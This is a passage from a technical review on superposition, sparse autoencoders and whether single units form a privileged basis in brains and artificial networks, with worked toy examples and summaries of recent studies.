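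Automated scoring still needs a random control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports comparisons in which random directions, frozen during training, scored nearly as well as learned ones on several automated measures. Neurophysiologists could run a similar control by replacing each neuron with a random weighted sum of all the recorded neurons and checking whether the sum's preferred stimuli look as coherent as the neuron's.

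## Superposition and sparse dictionaries in artificial networks

When no single unit represents a feature, researchers can look for a combination of units that does. The usual method adapts sparse coding, Olshausen and Field's model of the visual cortex, to the activity of an artificial network. It assumes that the network stores more features than it has units, and that a readout can still recover them. Whether the features can be recovered depends on how often they occur and on the kind of readout.

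### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example in which one unit stores two independent features. Each feature has the value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The unit's activity *h* is the first feature minus the second, so it is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

A *rectified* readout sets negative values to zero. It recovers the first feature when applied to *h* and the second when applied to −*h*. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. This happens with probability *p*², and each feature has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the unexplained share of the variance is *p*/(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the features become rarer.

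A linear readout cannot discard the negative values. Its best estimate of the first feature is *p* + *h*/2, which is close to ½ when only that feature is present and close to −½ when only the other is. Each feature contributes half the variance of *h*, so the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

| Probability of each feature | Variance explained, rectified readout | Variance explained, best linear readout |
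|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |

The unit could instead store one feature perfectly and ignore the other. If the readout always outputs 0 for the ignored feature, the average squared error is *p*, compared with 2*p*² for the shared code. When *p* = 0.01, sharing reduces the error fifty-fold.

Olah warned that a linear probe can succeed even when a code has no feature for what it detects. This example shows the opposite risk, that a linear probe can do badly on a feature that a rectified readout would recover almost perfectly. Karantzas and colleagues found a similar arrangement in V1 and V4, where some neurons fire above their steady rate for one kind of feature and below it for another.

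### A small network that learns to share

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training produces such codes. One network in the paper receives the values of five features, compresses them into two numbers and is trained to reproduce all five. It learns a direction in the plane for each feature. To reproduce a feature, it takes the inner product of the two numbers with that feature's direction, adds a constant called a bias, and sets negative results to zero. Errors on some features count more than errors on others.

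| Features | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Rarely zero | The two most important features at right angles, the other three missing |
| Zero 80% of the time | The four most important features as two opposite pairs, the fifth missing |
| Zero 90% of the time | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

Each opposite pair repeats the one-dimensional example. In the pentagon, however, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. When one feature is on, setting negative values to zero removes the cross-talk at the two distant features but not at the two neighbours. A negative bias can remove the rest. With directions of length about 1.20 and a bias of about −0.45, the network correctly reproduces an input in which one feature is 1 and all the others are 0.

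This solution has two drawbacks. A feature with the value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28. And if two features that are not neighbours are both on, neither appears in the output, while the feature between them, which is off, appears at 0.45. Rosenfeld and Touretzky would have called this false feature a ghost. Sparsity makes the pentagon worthwhile because features are then rarely on together. If the features are independent, two or more are on together for 26% of inputs when each is zero 80% of the time, but for only 8% when each is zero 90% of the time.

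According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Adam Scherlis and colleagues showed a more exact condition in a related model in 2022. Features share dimensions in their model only if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time (or more than 79%). Even then, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The most important features get a dimension each, and the least important get none.

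Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. They chose the features themselves, so they could see directly which ones the network had stored, whereas nobody knows the features of a trained language model in advance.

### How many units are enough

Suppose a network has *m* units, and at most *k* of the features it represents are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that, for a simple readout to work on every set of active features, *m* must grow in proportion to *k*², but only roughly in proportion to *k* for it to work on most random sets. The worst case is a set whose cross-talk all has the same sign.

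*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues that better directions or readout weights cannot avoid the worst case. A single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of units nearly proportional to *k*² times the logarithm of *n*. The proof applies when *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

A more elaborate readout can search for the sparsest set of features that would produce the observed activity, as the inference step in Olshausen and Field's model does. Results in compressed sensing show that this search can succeed with on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) units, provided the features' directions are such that different sparse combinations always produce clearly different activity. No readout can distinguish two combinations that produce exactly the same activity, as black and white do in the three-colour example.

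The formulas leave out constant factors, so they predict the growth in the number of units more accurately than the number itself. The table starts from 20 active features out of a million.

| Change | Extra units, one linear readout | Extra units, sparse search |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many features active at once | About 300% | About 87% |
| Twice as many features in total | About 5% | About 6% |

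A network needs fewer units to store features than to compute new ones. A layer of *m* units can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. But in 2024 Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a much lower limit for detecting whether both features in a pair are active. A network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can do this for only on the order of *m*²/log *m* pairs, if it must be able to handle any choice of pairs.

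Small networks can learn to share units for such computations. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) explain the mechanism with the example of a network that must detect whether inputs 3 and 6 are both on. The network connects both inputs to hidden units 4 and 10, each of which responds only when both inputs are on, like the third unit in the mouse example. The same units can also help detect other pairs, which makes them polysemantic.

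Adler and colleagues found such groups much more often than expected by chance in small networks trained on logical formulas. They identified the groups from the signs of the weights, without fitting a dictionary to the activity. This is direct evidence about how a network computes, but only for tasks whose features the researchers already knew.

### From word senses to sparse autoencoders

Researchers applied sparse coding to language representations before the current interest in superposition. Older word embeddings give each written word a single vector, whatever the context, and Klindt and colleagues list attempts since 1989 to find meaningful components in such vectors. In a 2015 study, volunteers looked for the odd one out in lists of words, such as *elephant* among *one*, *two* and *three*. The odd word is easier to spot if the words that score highest on a dimension belong together.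 Volunteers succeeded 57% of the time when the lists came from the original dimensions of the vectors, and 71% of the time when they came from a sparse code.

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect such components. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of vectors for its meanings, weighted by how often each occurs. The vector for *bank* would combine a direction for finance with one for rivers. They used sparse coding to recover the meanings, and checked the results by asking volunteers to pick out a word's true meanings from a list that also contained false ones.

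In these vectors, the mixture is the same wherever the word appears, so *bank* has its financial component even in a sentence about rivers. Modern language models produce new activity for each word in its context, and researchers expect the active features to change with it. They look for these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce the activity of another network. If **h** is the activity of one layer, the autoencoder computes

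*z<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, **u***<sub>i</sub>* · **h** + *b<sub>i</sub>*)

for each of its hidden units, known as *latents*, and reconstructs **h** as **c** + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>***d***<sub>i</sub>*. Training adjusts the encoder weights **u***<sub>i</sub>*, the dictionary directions **d***<sub>i</sub>* and the constants to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the *z<sub>i</sub>*. Some versions instead fix how many latents may be active.

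The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, about 12 million of which were ever active. Neither figure is a count of the model's features, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary and several latents may represent one feature.

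### What changed from the visual-cortex model

Olshausen and Field fitted their dictionary to images, and the coefficients represented the activity of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is fitted to the activity of a network's units, and its coefficients estimate the strengths of hidden features. Its latents therefore do not correspond to any of the network's units. A latent that responds to only one thing shows that the activity contains a direction for that thing, but not that the network has a dedicated unit for it.

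The autoencoder also replaces iterative inference with a single pass. In the visual-cortex model, units compete until they settle on a sparse description. In a sparse autoencoder of the form above, each latent computes one weighted sum and applies a threshold, regardless of which other latents are active. This is much faster than iterative inference, but it can't always produce the same code.

The earlier two-pixel example shows why. Its third unit responded when both pixels were lit but stayed silent when only one was, however brightly. A latent that stays silent for either pixel alone, at every brightness, cannot have a positive weight on either one. Its constant cannot be positive either, because it must stay silent when both pixels are dark. With no positive weight or constant, it cannot respond to the two pixels together.

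Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this simple encoder cannot recover features as well as full sparse coding can. In experiments, more powerful encoders improved recovery. Supporters of the simple encoder argue that if recovering a feature takes a long search, the network itself may be unable to use that feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the articles making this argument did not test it.

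The most ambitious change is the claim that the dictionary contains features the network uses. A dictionary can reproduce the network's activity well without supporting this claim, because training rewards it for explaining variance whether or not that variance affects the output. In one network, a standard autoencoder had a cluster of 593 latents around a single high-variance direction. Changing activity along this direction barely affected the network's output, except at the first word of a text. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the output and the activity in later layers had only two latents in that cluster.

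The sparsity penalty can also hide composition. Suppose a network represents red and circle as two directions at right angles, and a red circle activates both with a strength of 1. Separate latents for the two features have a total activity of 2, while a single latent for red circles, pointing halfway between the directions, needs only 1.41. So with enough latents, the penalty favours Thorpe's local code even if the network uses the semi-local one.

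In a related failure, a specific latent replaces a general one. For example, a latent for words that begin with a certain letter may fail to activate on a word that has its own latent. One design counters this by training small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on their own. In a test with first letters, the design reduced a score for such failures from 0.49 to 0.05, but this result shows only that it works for a feature the researchers had named in advance.

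### Polysemantic units without superposition

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because of polysemantic units, but such units are weak evidence of superposition. The features may instead lie along directions that are at right angles to one another but not aligned with single units, as with the hippocampal neurons.

Polysemantic units can also appear in networks with enough units to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed this in 2024. The random weights at the start of training can favour the same unit for several features, and noise or a training rule that encourages sparse activity can keep those features on that unit. If ten features each settled on one of 100 units at random, there would be a 37% chance that at least two of them shared a unit.

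Ambiguous words can also make a unit look polysemantic. A unit that responds to *bank* in texts about loans and in texts about rivers seems to respond to two unrelated things, but it may respond only to the written word. A researcher could test whether it also responds to *lender* and *shore*. If it does not, the unit is responding to an ambiguous word rather than to two separate meanings. This test matters most for units close to the input, where the network has used little of the surrounding context.

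To demonstrate superposition, researchers need to show that a readout can recover features whose directions overlap, and that there are more of these features than units. A 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues met part of this standard. They found single units in the early layers of language models that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, the sum of three units' activations distinguished it almost perfectly from the other sequences tested. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but did not try to show that the layer had more features than units. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

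### A theory of recovery and its gaps

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines three lines of research into an argument for dictionary learning. Identifiability theory, which studies when hidden causes can be recovered from data, shows that networks trained to classify can recover the features behind their inputs up to a linear mixture. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixture. Tests based on human judgements then check whether the recovered features make sense to people.

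A 2025 preprint by Klindt and colleagues, which has the same three steps, illustrates the linear mixture. They added a vision network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the network's activity for a picture of both. Across ten such comparisons, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activity but not in the pixels.

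The steps do not yet form a complete argument. As the preprint acknowledges, the theorem behind the linear mixture assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are features, whereas superposition requires fewer dimensions than features. The final step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. But Elhage and colleagues note that a network that predicts how proteins fold could learn a chemical structure that no one understands yet. Human judges might then prefer a familiar but incorrect feature.

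### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these combinations, giving each the correct number of latents and a target of 20 active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and that of some latent was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

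| Autoencoder | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three less successful types still explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally common. When frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71% but recovered almost only the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. The test is demanding, since *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions, but TopK scored almost perfectly, so the directions can be found.

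The correct features of a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with restricted ones. In the main comparison, each latent in the restricted dictionaries started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
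| Accuracy in predicting when a latent is active from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Chance is 0.5 for both accuracies. The last measure tests, for example, whether replacing the latents' values for Paris with those for Tokyo makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

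The restriction still lets each latent turn a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one. In the 2,304-dimensional space used here, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction. The encoder was also free to learn. The comparison shows that dictionaries can score well without learning precise directions, but not that the directions are irrelevant.

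In a stricter control with completely fixed random directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and success in editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Scores for detecting a concept with one latent hardly fell, and at one level of sparsity the fixed and trained dictionaries both scored 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

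Other tests separate learned from random dictionaries more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one in which GPT-2 had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Dictionaries with fixed random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answer through a few latents.

Another experiment used a network trained on records of chess games, so that the dictionaries could be checked against the actual board position. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from the trained network's activity, while dictionaries fitted to an untrained network scored 0.01. Their latents therefore reflected something the network had learned. But linear probes trained on the same activity to detect each property of the board scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some information that a simple readout could recover.

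## Is the single neuron a special axis in brains and networks?

Researchers who fit a sparse dictionary to a network's activity look for features in all directions and don't favor those of single units, whereas most of the neuroscience described so far concerns what single neurons respond to. To decide which approach makes more sense, we can ask whether the brain or network would work equally well if we rotated the population's activity, so that each unit carried a weighted mixture of the old responses. If it would, a neuron's tuning is an accident of how the system developed, but if it would work less well, the tuning is evidence about the code.

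### What a rotation changes

Suppose two units represent a sound's loudness and pitch, both measured relative to an average sound. In the original code, each unit carries one feature. In the rotated code, unit 1 carries 0.8 × loudness + 0.6 × pitch, and unit 2 carries −0.6 × loudness + 0.8 × pitch.

| Loudness and pitch | Original code: units 1 and 2 | Rotated code: units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
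| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.4, 0.2 |

Both units in the rotated code respond to both features, so a researcher might call them polysemantic. But a linear readout can still recover loudness exactly, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and pitch with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The distance between any two sounds is the same in both codes. Independent noise of equal size harms both codes equally, as with the fully mixed neurons in Orhan and Ma's best case.

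A system has a *privileged basis* if something in it treats the axes of single units differently from other directions. For example, a threshold that acts on each unit separately does this. A privileged axis can represent more than one thing. Two networks could each learn a unit that responds to both cats and cars, and that unit's axis could matter in both networks.

Many standard methods cannot detect a privileged basis. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that common measures of similarity between neural populations deliberately ignore rotations, so these measures would score the two codes in the table as identical. They propose a stricter measure that matches individual units, even between populations of different sizes. Linear regression, another common method, is also very flexible, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes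 the concern that this flexibility makes it harder to tell the brain's mechanism from alternatives.

### Matching neurons across individuals

If the axes are accidental, they should differ from one individual to the next. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this with several types of neural data from different brain systems, and with convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and explains how it works.

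For each unit in one system, the researchers find the unit in the other system whose responses correlate with it most strongly. They measure each pair's correlation on new stimuli and average the results over all units to get a score. Then they rotate one system's activity at random and repeat the procedure. Because a rotation preserves all distances, any drop in the score must come from the axes. For example, if two people both use the original code for sounds, and loudness and pitch vary independently and by equal amounts, their score is 1. If we rotate one person's code as in the table, each unit's best match has a correlation of only 0.8.

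Khosla and colleagues found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in sensory cortex and in convolutional networks matched better than randomly rotated axes and came fairly close to the best match any rotation could achieve.

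Some of the brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in small volumes called voxels. A voxel contains a great many neurons, so matching voxels are direct evidence only about the average tuning of the neurons in them. They are evidence about single neurons only if neighbouring neurons have similar tuning. The match between convolutional networks does not have this problem, because researchers can record each unit separately.

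Networks also develop selective units without any signal that a category matters, as *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out. This makes it less likely that people's neurons for faces and food exist because these things matter to people. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained without category labels. Removing the units for one category caused specific failures of recognition, and the units predicted responses in the matching regions of human visual cortex.

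### Thresholds and shared axes

When the units in a layer set negative inputs to zero, the layer's output depends on the axes along which they do so. For example, if two units receive 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, one unit receives their sum divided by √2 and the other their difference divided by √2. These values are 0 and 1.41, and the units leave both unchanged because neither is negative. Rotating the outputs back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

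This can force separately trained networks to share axes. Suppose two units in one network receive inputs *x* and *y*, a unit in a second network receives *x* + *y*, and all three set negative inputs to zero. No weighted sum of the first network's outputs can reproduce the second network's output for all *x* and *y*.

- When *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, the first network's outputs are 1 and 0, and the second network's output is 0. The weight on the first output must therefore be 0.
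- When *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, the same reasoning shows that the weight on the second output must be 0.
- When both inputs are 1, the second network's output is 2, which two weights of 0 cannot produce.

Adding a constant would not help, because all the outputs are 0 when both inputs are negative. If two such networks match linearly both before and after the threshold, the match must pair individual units, not mix them.

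*Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this argument for whole networks. It also shows that, under further conditions, a linear match at the final layer forces the units one layer earlier to match, and that this step repeats back through the network. This stronger result applies to *minimal* networks, but real networks are often much larger than their task requires. The theory also explains only why axes recur in different networks, so the recurring units could still be polysemantic.

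### When single-purpose units save energy

James Whittington and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of when a unit will carry only one variable, and William Dorrell and colleagues developed it further in 2025. The theory starts from the facts that neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy.

The simplest case has two variables, *x* and *y*, which range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A pure code has one unit for each. Firing rates can't be negative, so the unit for *x* needs a baseline of 1 and fires at *x* + 1. The rotated code has units for (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. If every combination of *x* and *y* occurs, each of these can fall as low as −1.41, so each unit needs a baseline of 1.41.

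If we measure energy by the average squared firing rate, each unit uses energy equal to the variance of its firing plus the square of its baseline. A rotation leaves the total variance unchanged, so the two codes' energy use differs only because of their baselines. These add 1² + 1² = 2 for the pure code and 1.41² + 1.41² ≈ 4 for the rotated one. If firing rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and both would use the same energy.

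The result depends on which combinations of the variables occur.

| Combinations that occur | Baseline of each pure unit | Baseline of each rotated unit | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (a square) | 1 | 1.41 | Pure |
| *x*² + *y*² is at most 1 (a disc) | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| \|*x*\| + \|*y*\| is at most 1 (a diamond) | 1 | 0.71 | Rotated |

In the diamond, *x* and *y* are never extreme at the same time, so their sum and difference stay within a smaller range. Correlation alone does not have this effect. If *x* and *y* usually rise and fall together but all four extreme combinations occasionally occur, the pure code is still more efficient, because the baseline depends on the lowest value, not how often it occurs.

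This theory's calculation assumes that later neurons need only *x* and *y*. If they need the exclusive-or of the two, a linear readout cannot get it from either code in the table, so the brain needs nonlinear mixing even if it is less efficient. This may reconcile the theory with the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons, which seems to conflict with it because the monkeys' tasks presented objects in many combinations. The calculation also assumes at least one unit for each variable, so it does not apply to superposition.

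### Units and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of unit. The first are the entries of the *residual stream*, a shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The second are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer. The argument from thresholds applies only to the MLP units, because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own input. This gives them a privileged basis by construction.

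The residual stream has no such function. If we rotated it and adjusted all the weights that read from or write to it, the model's output would stay essentially the same. Researchers have therefore often assumed that its coordinates are arbitrary.

De Varda and colleagues tested this assumption on the hidden states of 12 language models from six families. They made 11 comparisons between different models and one between two training runs of the same model, using 627 sentences. They also compared the 12 models with fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences in two experiments, selecting voxels that responded strongly to language and reliably to repeated sentences. The table shows the average correlation between each target and its best-matching axis.

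| Target | After a random rotation | Original axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units in other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Voxels, first experiment | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Voxels, second experiment | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The original axes did better in every comparison between models, and for all 12 models in both fMRI experiments. They also did better for most models on linguistic features such as grammatical correctness, word category and how pleasant a word's meaning is. The differences are small but too consistent to be chance. The pattern also appeared in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

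Rotations fitted to each target did much better than the original axes, except for the brain data, where the gap was smaller. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The gap is hard to interpret for linguistic features. Rotating an axis until it best matches one feature amounts to training a linear probe, so the gap shows that no single unit does as well as a probe. Even a network with a dedicated unit for each of its features would show a gap if the researchers tested different features.

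The advantage over random rotations also has more than one possible explanation. If a few units vary much more than the others, a rotation spreads their variation over every axis and can lower the correlations with everything else. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and a final punctuation mark or special token, because unusually large activity at these tokens inflated the results. Highly variable units could have a similar effect in the remaining text. The basis would still be privileged, since the variation would be concentrated in single units, but those units need not be meaningful.

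Most of the advantage develops during training. For pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens of text.

One possible cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the change to each weight separately. Suppose the error would fall fastest if one weight changed three times as much as another. Plain gradient descent changes them in that ratio whichever axes are used, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so its direction depends on the axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that Adam could lead each coordinate of the residual stream to take most of its input from a few MLP units, and so take on their tuning.

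They also fitted linear readouts for the linguistic features and found that the weights were concentrated on fewer units along the original axes than after random rotations. Because they trained the readouts themselves, this shows that a sparse readout is available, but not that the model uses one.

### Noise, energy, wiring and sampling

Khosla and colleagues report that the brain's axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring required, and improve generalisation under realistic biological constraints. Whether artificial units gain the same advantages depends on whether they face the same constraints.

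*Noise* in a neuron's spike count usually grows with its firing rate. In the square example, the rotated code's higher baselines would make a readout's estimate of *x* about 1.4 times as variable. Most artificial networks have no such noise once trained. The nearest counterpart is dropout, which silences random units during training. Like neural noise, it acts on each unit separately, so it can make single-unit axes special, but not every network uses it.

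*Energy* use favours low firing rates in neurons. Standard computer hardware, however, uses about the same energy to multiply by a large number as by a small one, and few training objectives penalise activity. Many penalise large weights, usually through the sum of their squares. For a loudness readout, that sum is 1 in both codes for sounds, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the penalty favours neither code. A penalty on absolute values would favour the original code, because 0.8 + 0.6 is more than 1.

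*Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells* also favour some axes. A neuron typically either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. In the rotated code for sounds, unit 2 would have to inhibit the readout for loudness and excite the one for pitch, so the brain would need an extra inhibitory cell between unit 2 and the loudness readout. The original code needs no negative weights. An artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, so this constraint doesn't apply to it unless researchers impose it.

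Researchers usually record only some of a brain's neurons, so they can miss matches that exist between animals. Suppose every neuron has exactly one counterpart in another animal, and researchers record 1% of the neurons in each. Only about 1% of the recorded neurons will have a recorded counterpart. A poor match between animals is therefore weak evidence against shared axes, unless many neurons have similar tuning. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so a poor match between networks is more informative.

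### Comparing features instead of neurons

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) explain in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that two networks can represent the same features and still have units that match poorly if they use superposition. For example, if a unit in one network carries a single feature and its closest match in the other carries that feature and two others equally, all uncorrelated, the correlation between the units is only 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one network pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best matches reach only 0.5.

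Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 sparse features, starting from different random weights. In the largest pairs, with 32 units per network, both networks represented nearly all the features. But they combined the features so differently that almost no unit had a match above 0.5 in the other network. Latents from sparse autoencoders matched much better than units did, though not perfectly.

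This seems to contradict the evidence for shared axes, but the features in these small networks were independent, so only their importance could influence which ones shared a unit. In natural images or text, some features occur together much more often than others, which could lead different networks to the same arrangement. Longon and colleagues suggest that networks might converge on similar arrangements, which would make matching units compatible with superposition.

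Superposition also affects measures that ignore rotations, because packing features into fewer dimensions changes the distances between activity patterns. Liu and colleagues calculated the effect on representational similarity analysis, which compares the similarity of each pair of stimuli in one system with its similarity in the other. If two networks represent the same *n* uncorrelated features along independent random directions in *m* units, their expected score is about *m*/(*m* + *n*). For 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is only about 0.09, even if a sparse readout could recover every feature from either network. Two networks that share all of their features can score lower than two that share only some, if the first two compress their features more.

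Sparse autoencoders can also improve comparisons with brains. Longon and colleagues used two image-recognition networks to predict fMRI responses to natural images in high-level visual areas. In the participant whose results they report in detail, replacing the networks' units with autoencoder latents raised prediction accuracy by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for the other. Three other participants showed similar patterns.

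These gains do not show that the brain uses superposition, since the researchers fitted the autoencoders to the networks and not to the brain. The autoencoders may also have constructed new features instead of recovering the networks' own, as Longon and colleagues acknowledge. An autoencoder computes each latent with a nonlinear step, so a linear regression on the latents can use information it could not extract from the units directly.

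Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues have decomposed brain data directly. They developed an automatic measure of how easy a direction's preferred images are to interpret, and used it in both artificial networks and biological recordings to find directions that make more sense to people than single neurons do. They consider the results evidence that the brain may use superposition. But, as with the hippocampal neurons, a rotated code could give the same result without superposition.

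The human visual cortex has three high-level pathways with different functions, yet a network trained on a single task predicts responses in all of them surprisingly well. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, used sparse decomposition to study this puzzle and found that the three pathways have clearly different sparse components. Good overall prediction can therefore hide differences along particular axes.

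Brains and artificial networks may also have similar structures on different axes. Karantzas and colleagues compare V1 and V4 neurons that fire more for one feature and less for another with DINO, an image network. DINO also has axes with opposite meanings at their two ends, but each axis is a direction across many units.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some prominent features may reliably get dedicated neurons, because tuning for edges and faces is so similar across individuals and species. This would fit the model by Scherlis and colleagues, in which the most important features each get their own dimension. If brains work the same way, neurons for common and important features should match better between individuals than neurons that carry rarer features. The axis test would hide this difference because it averages the match over all neurons.
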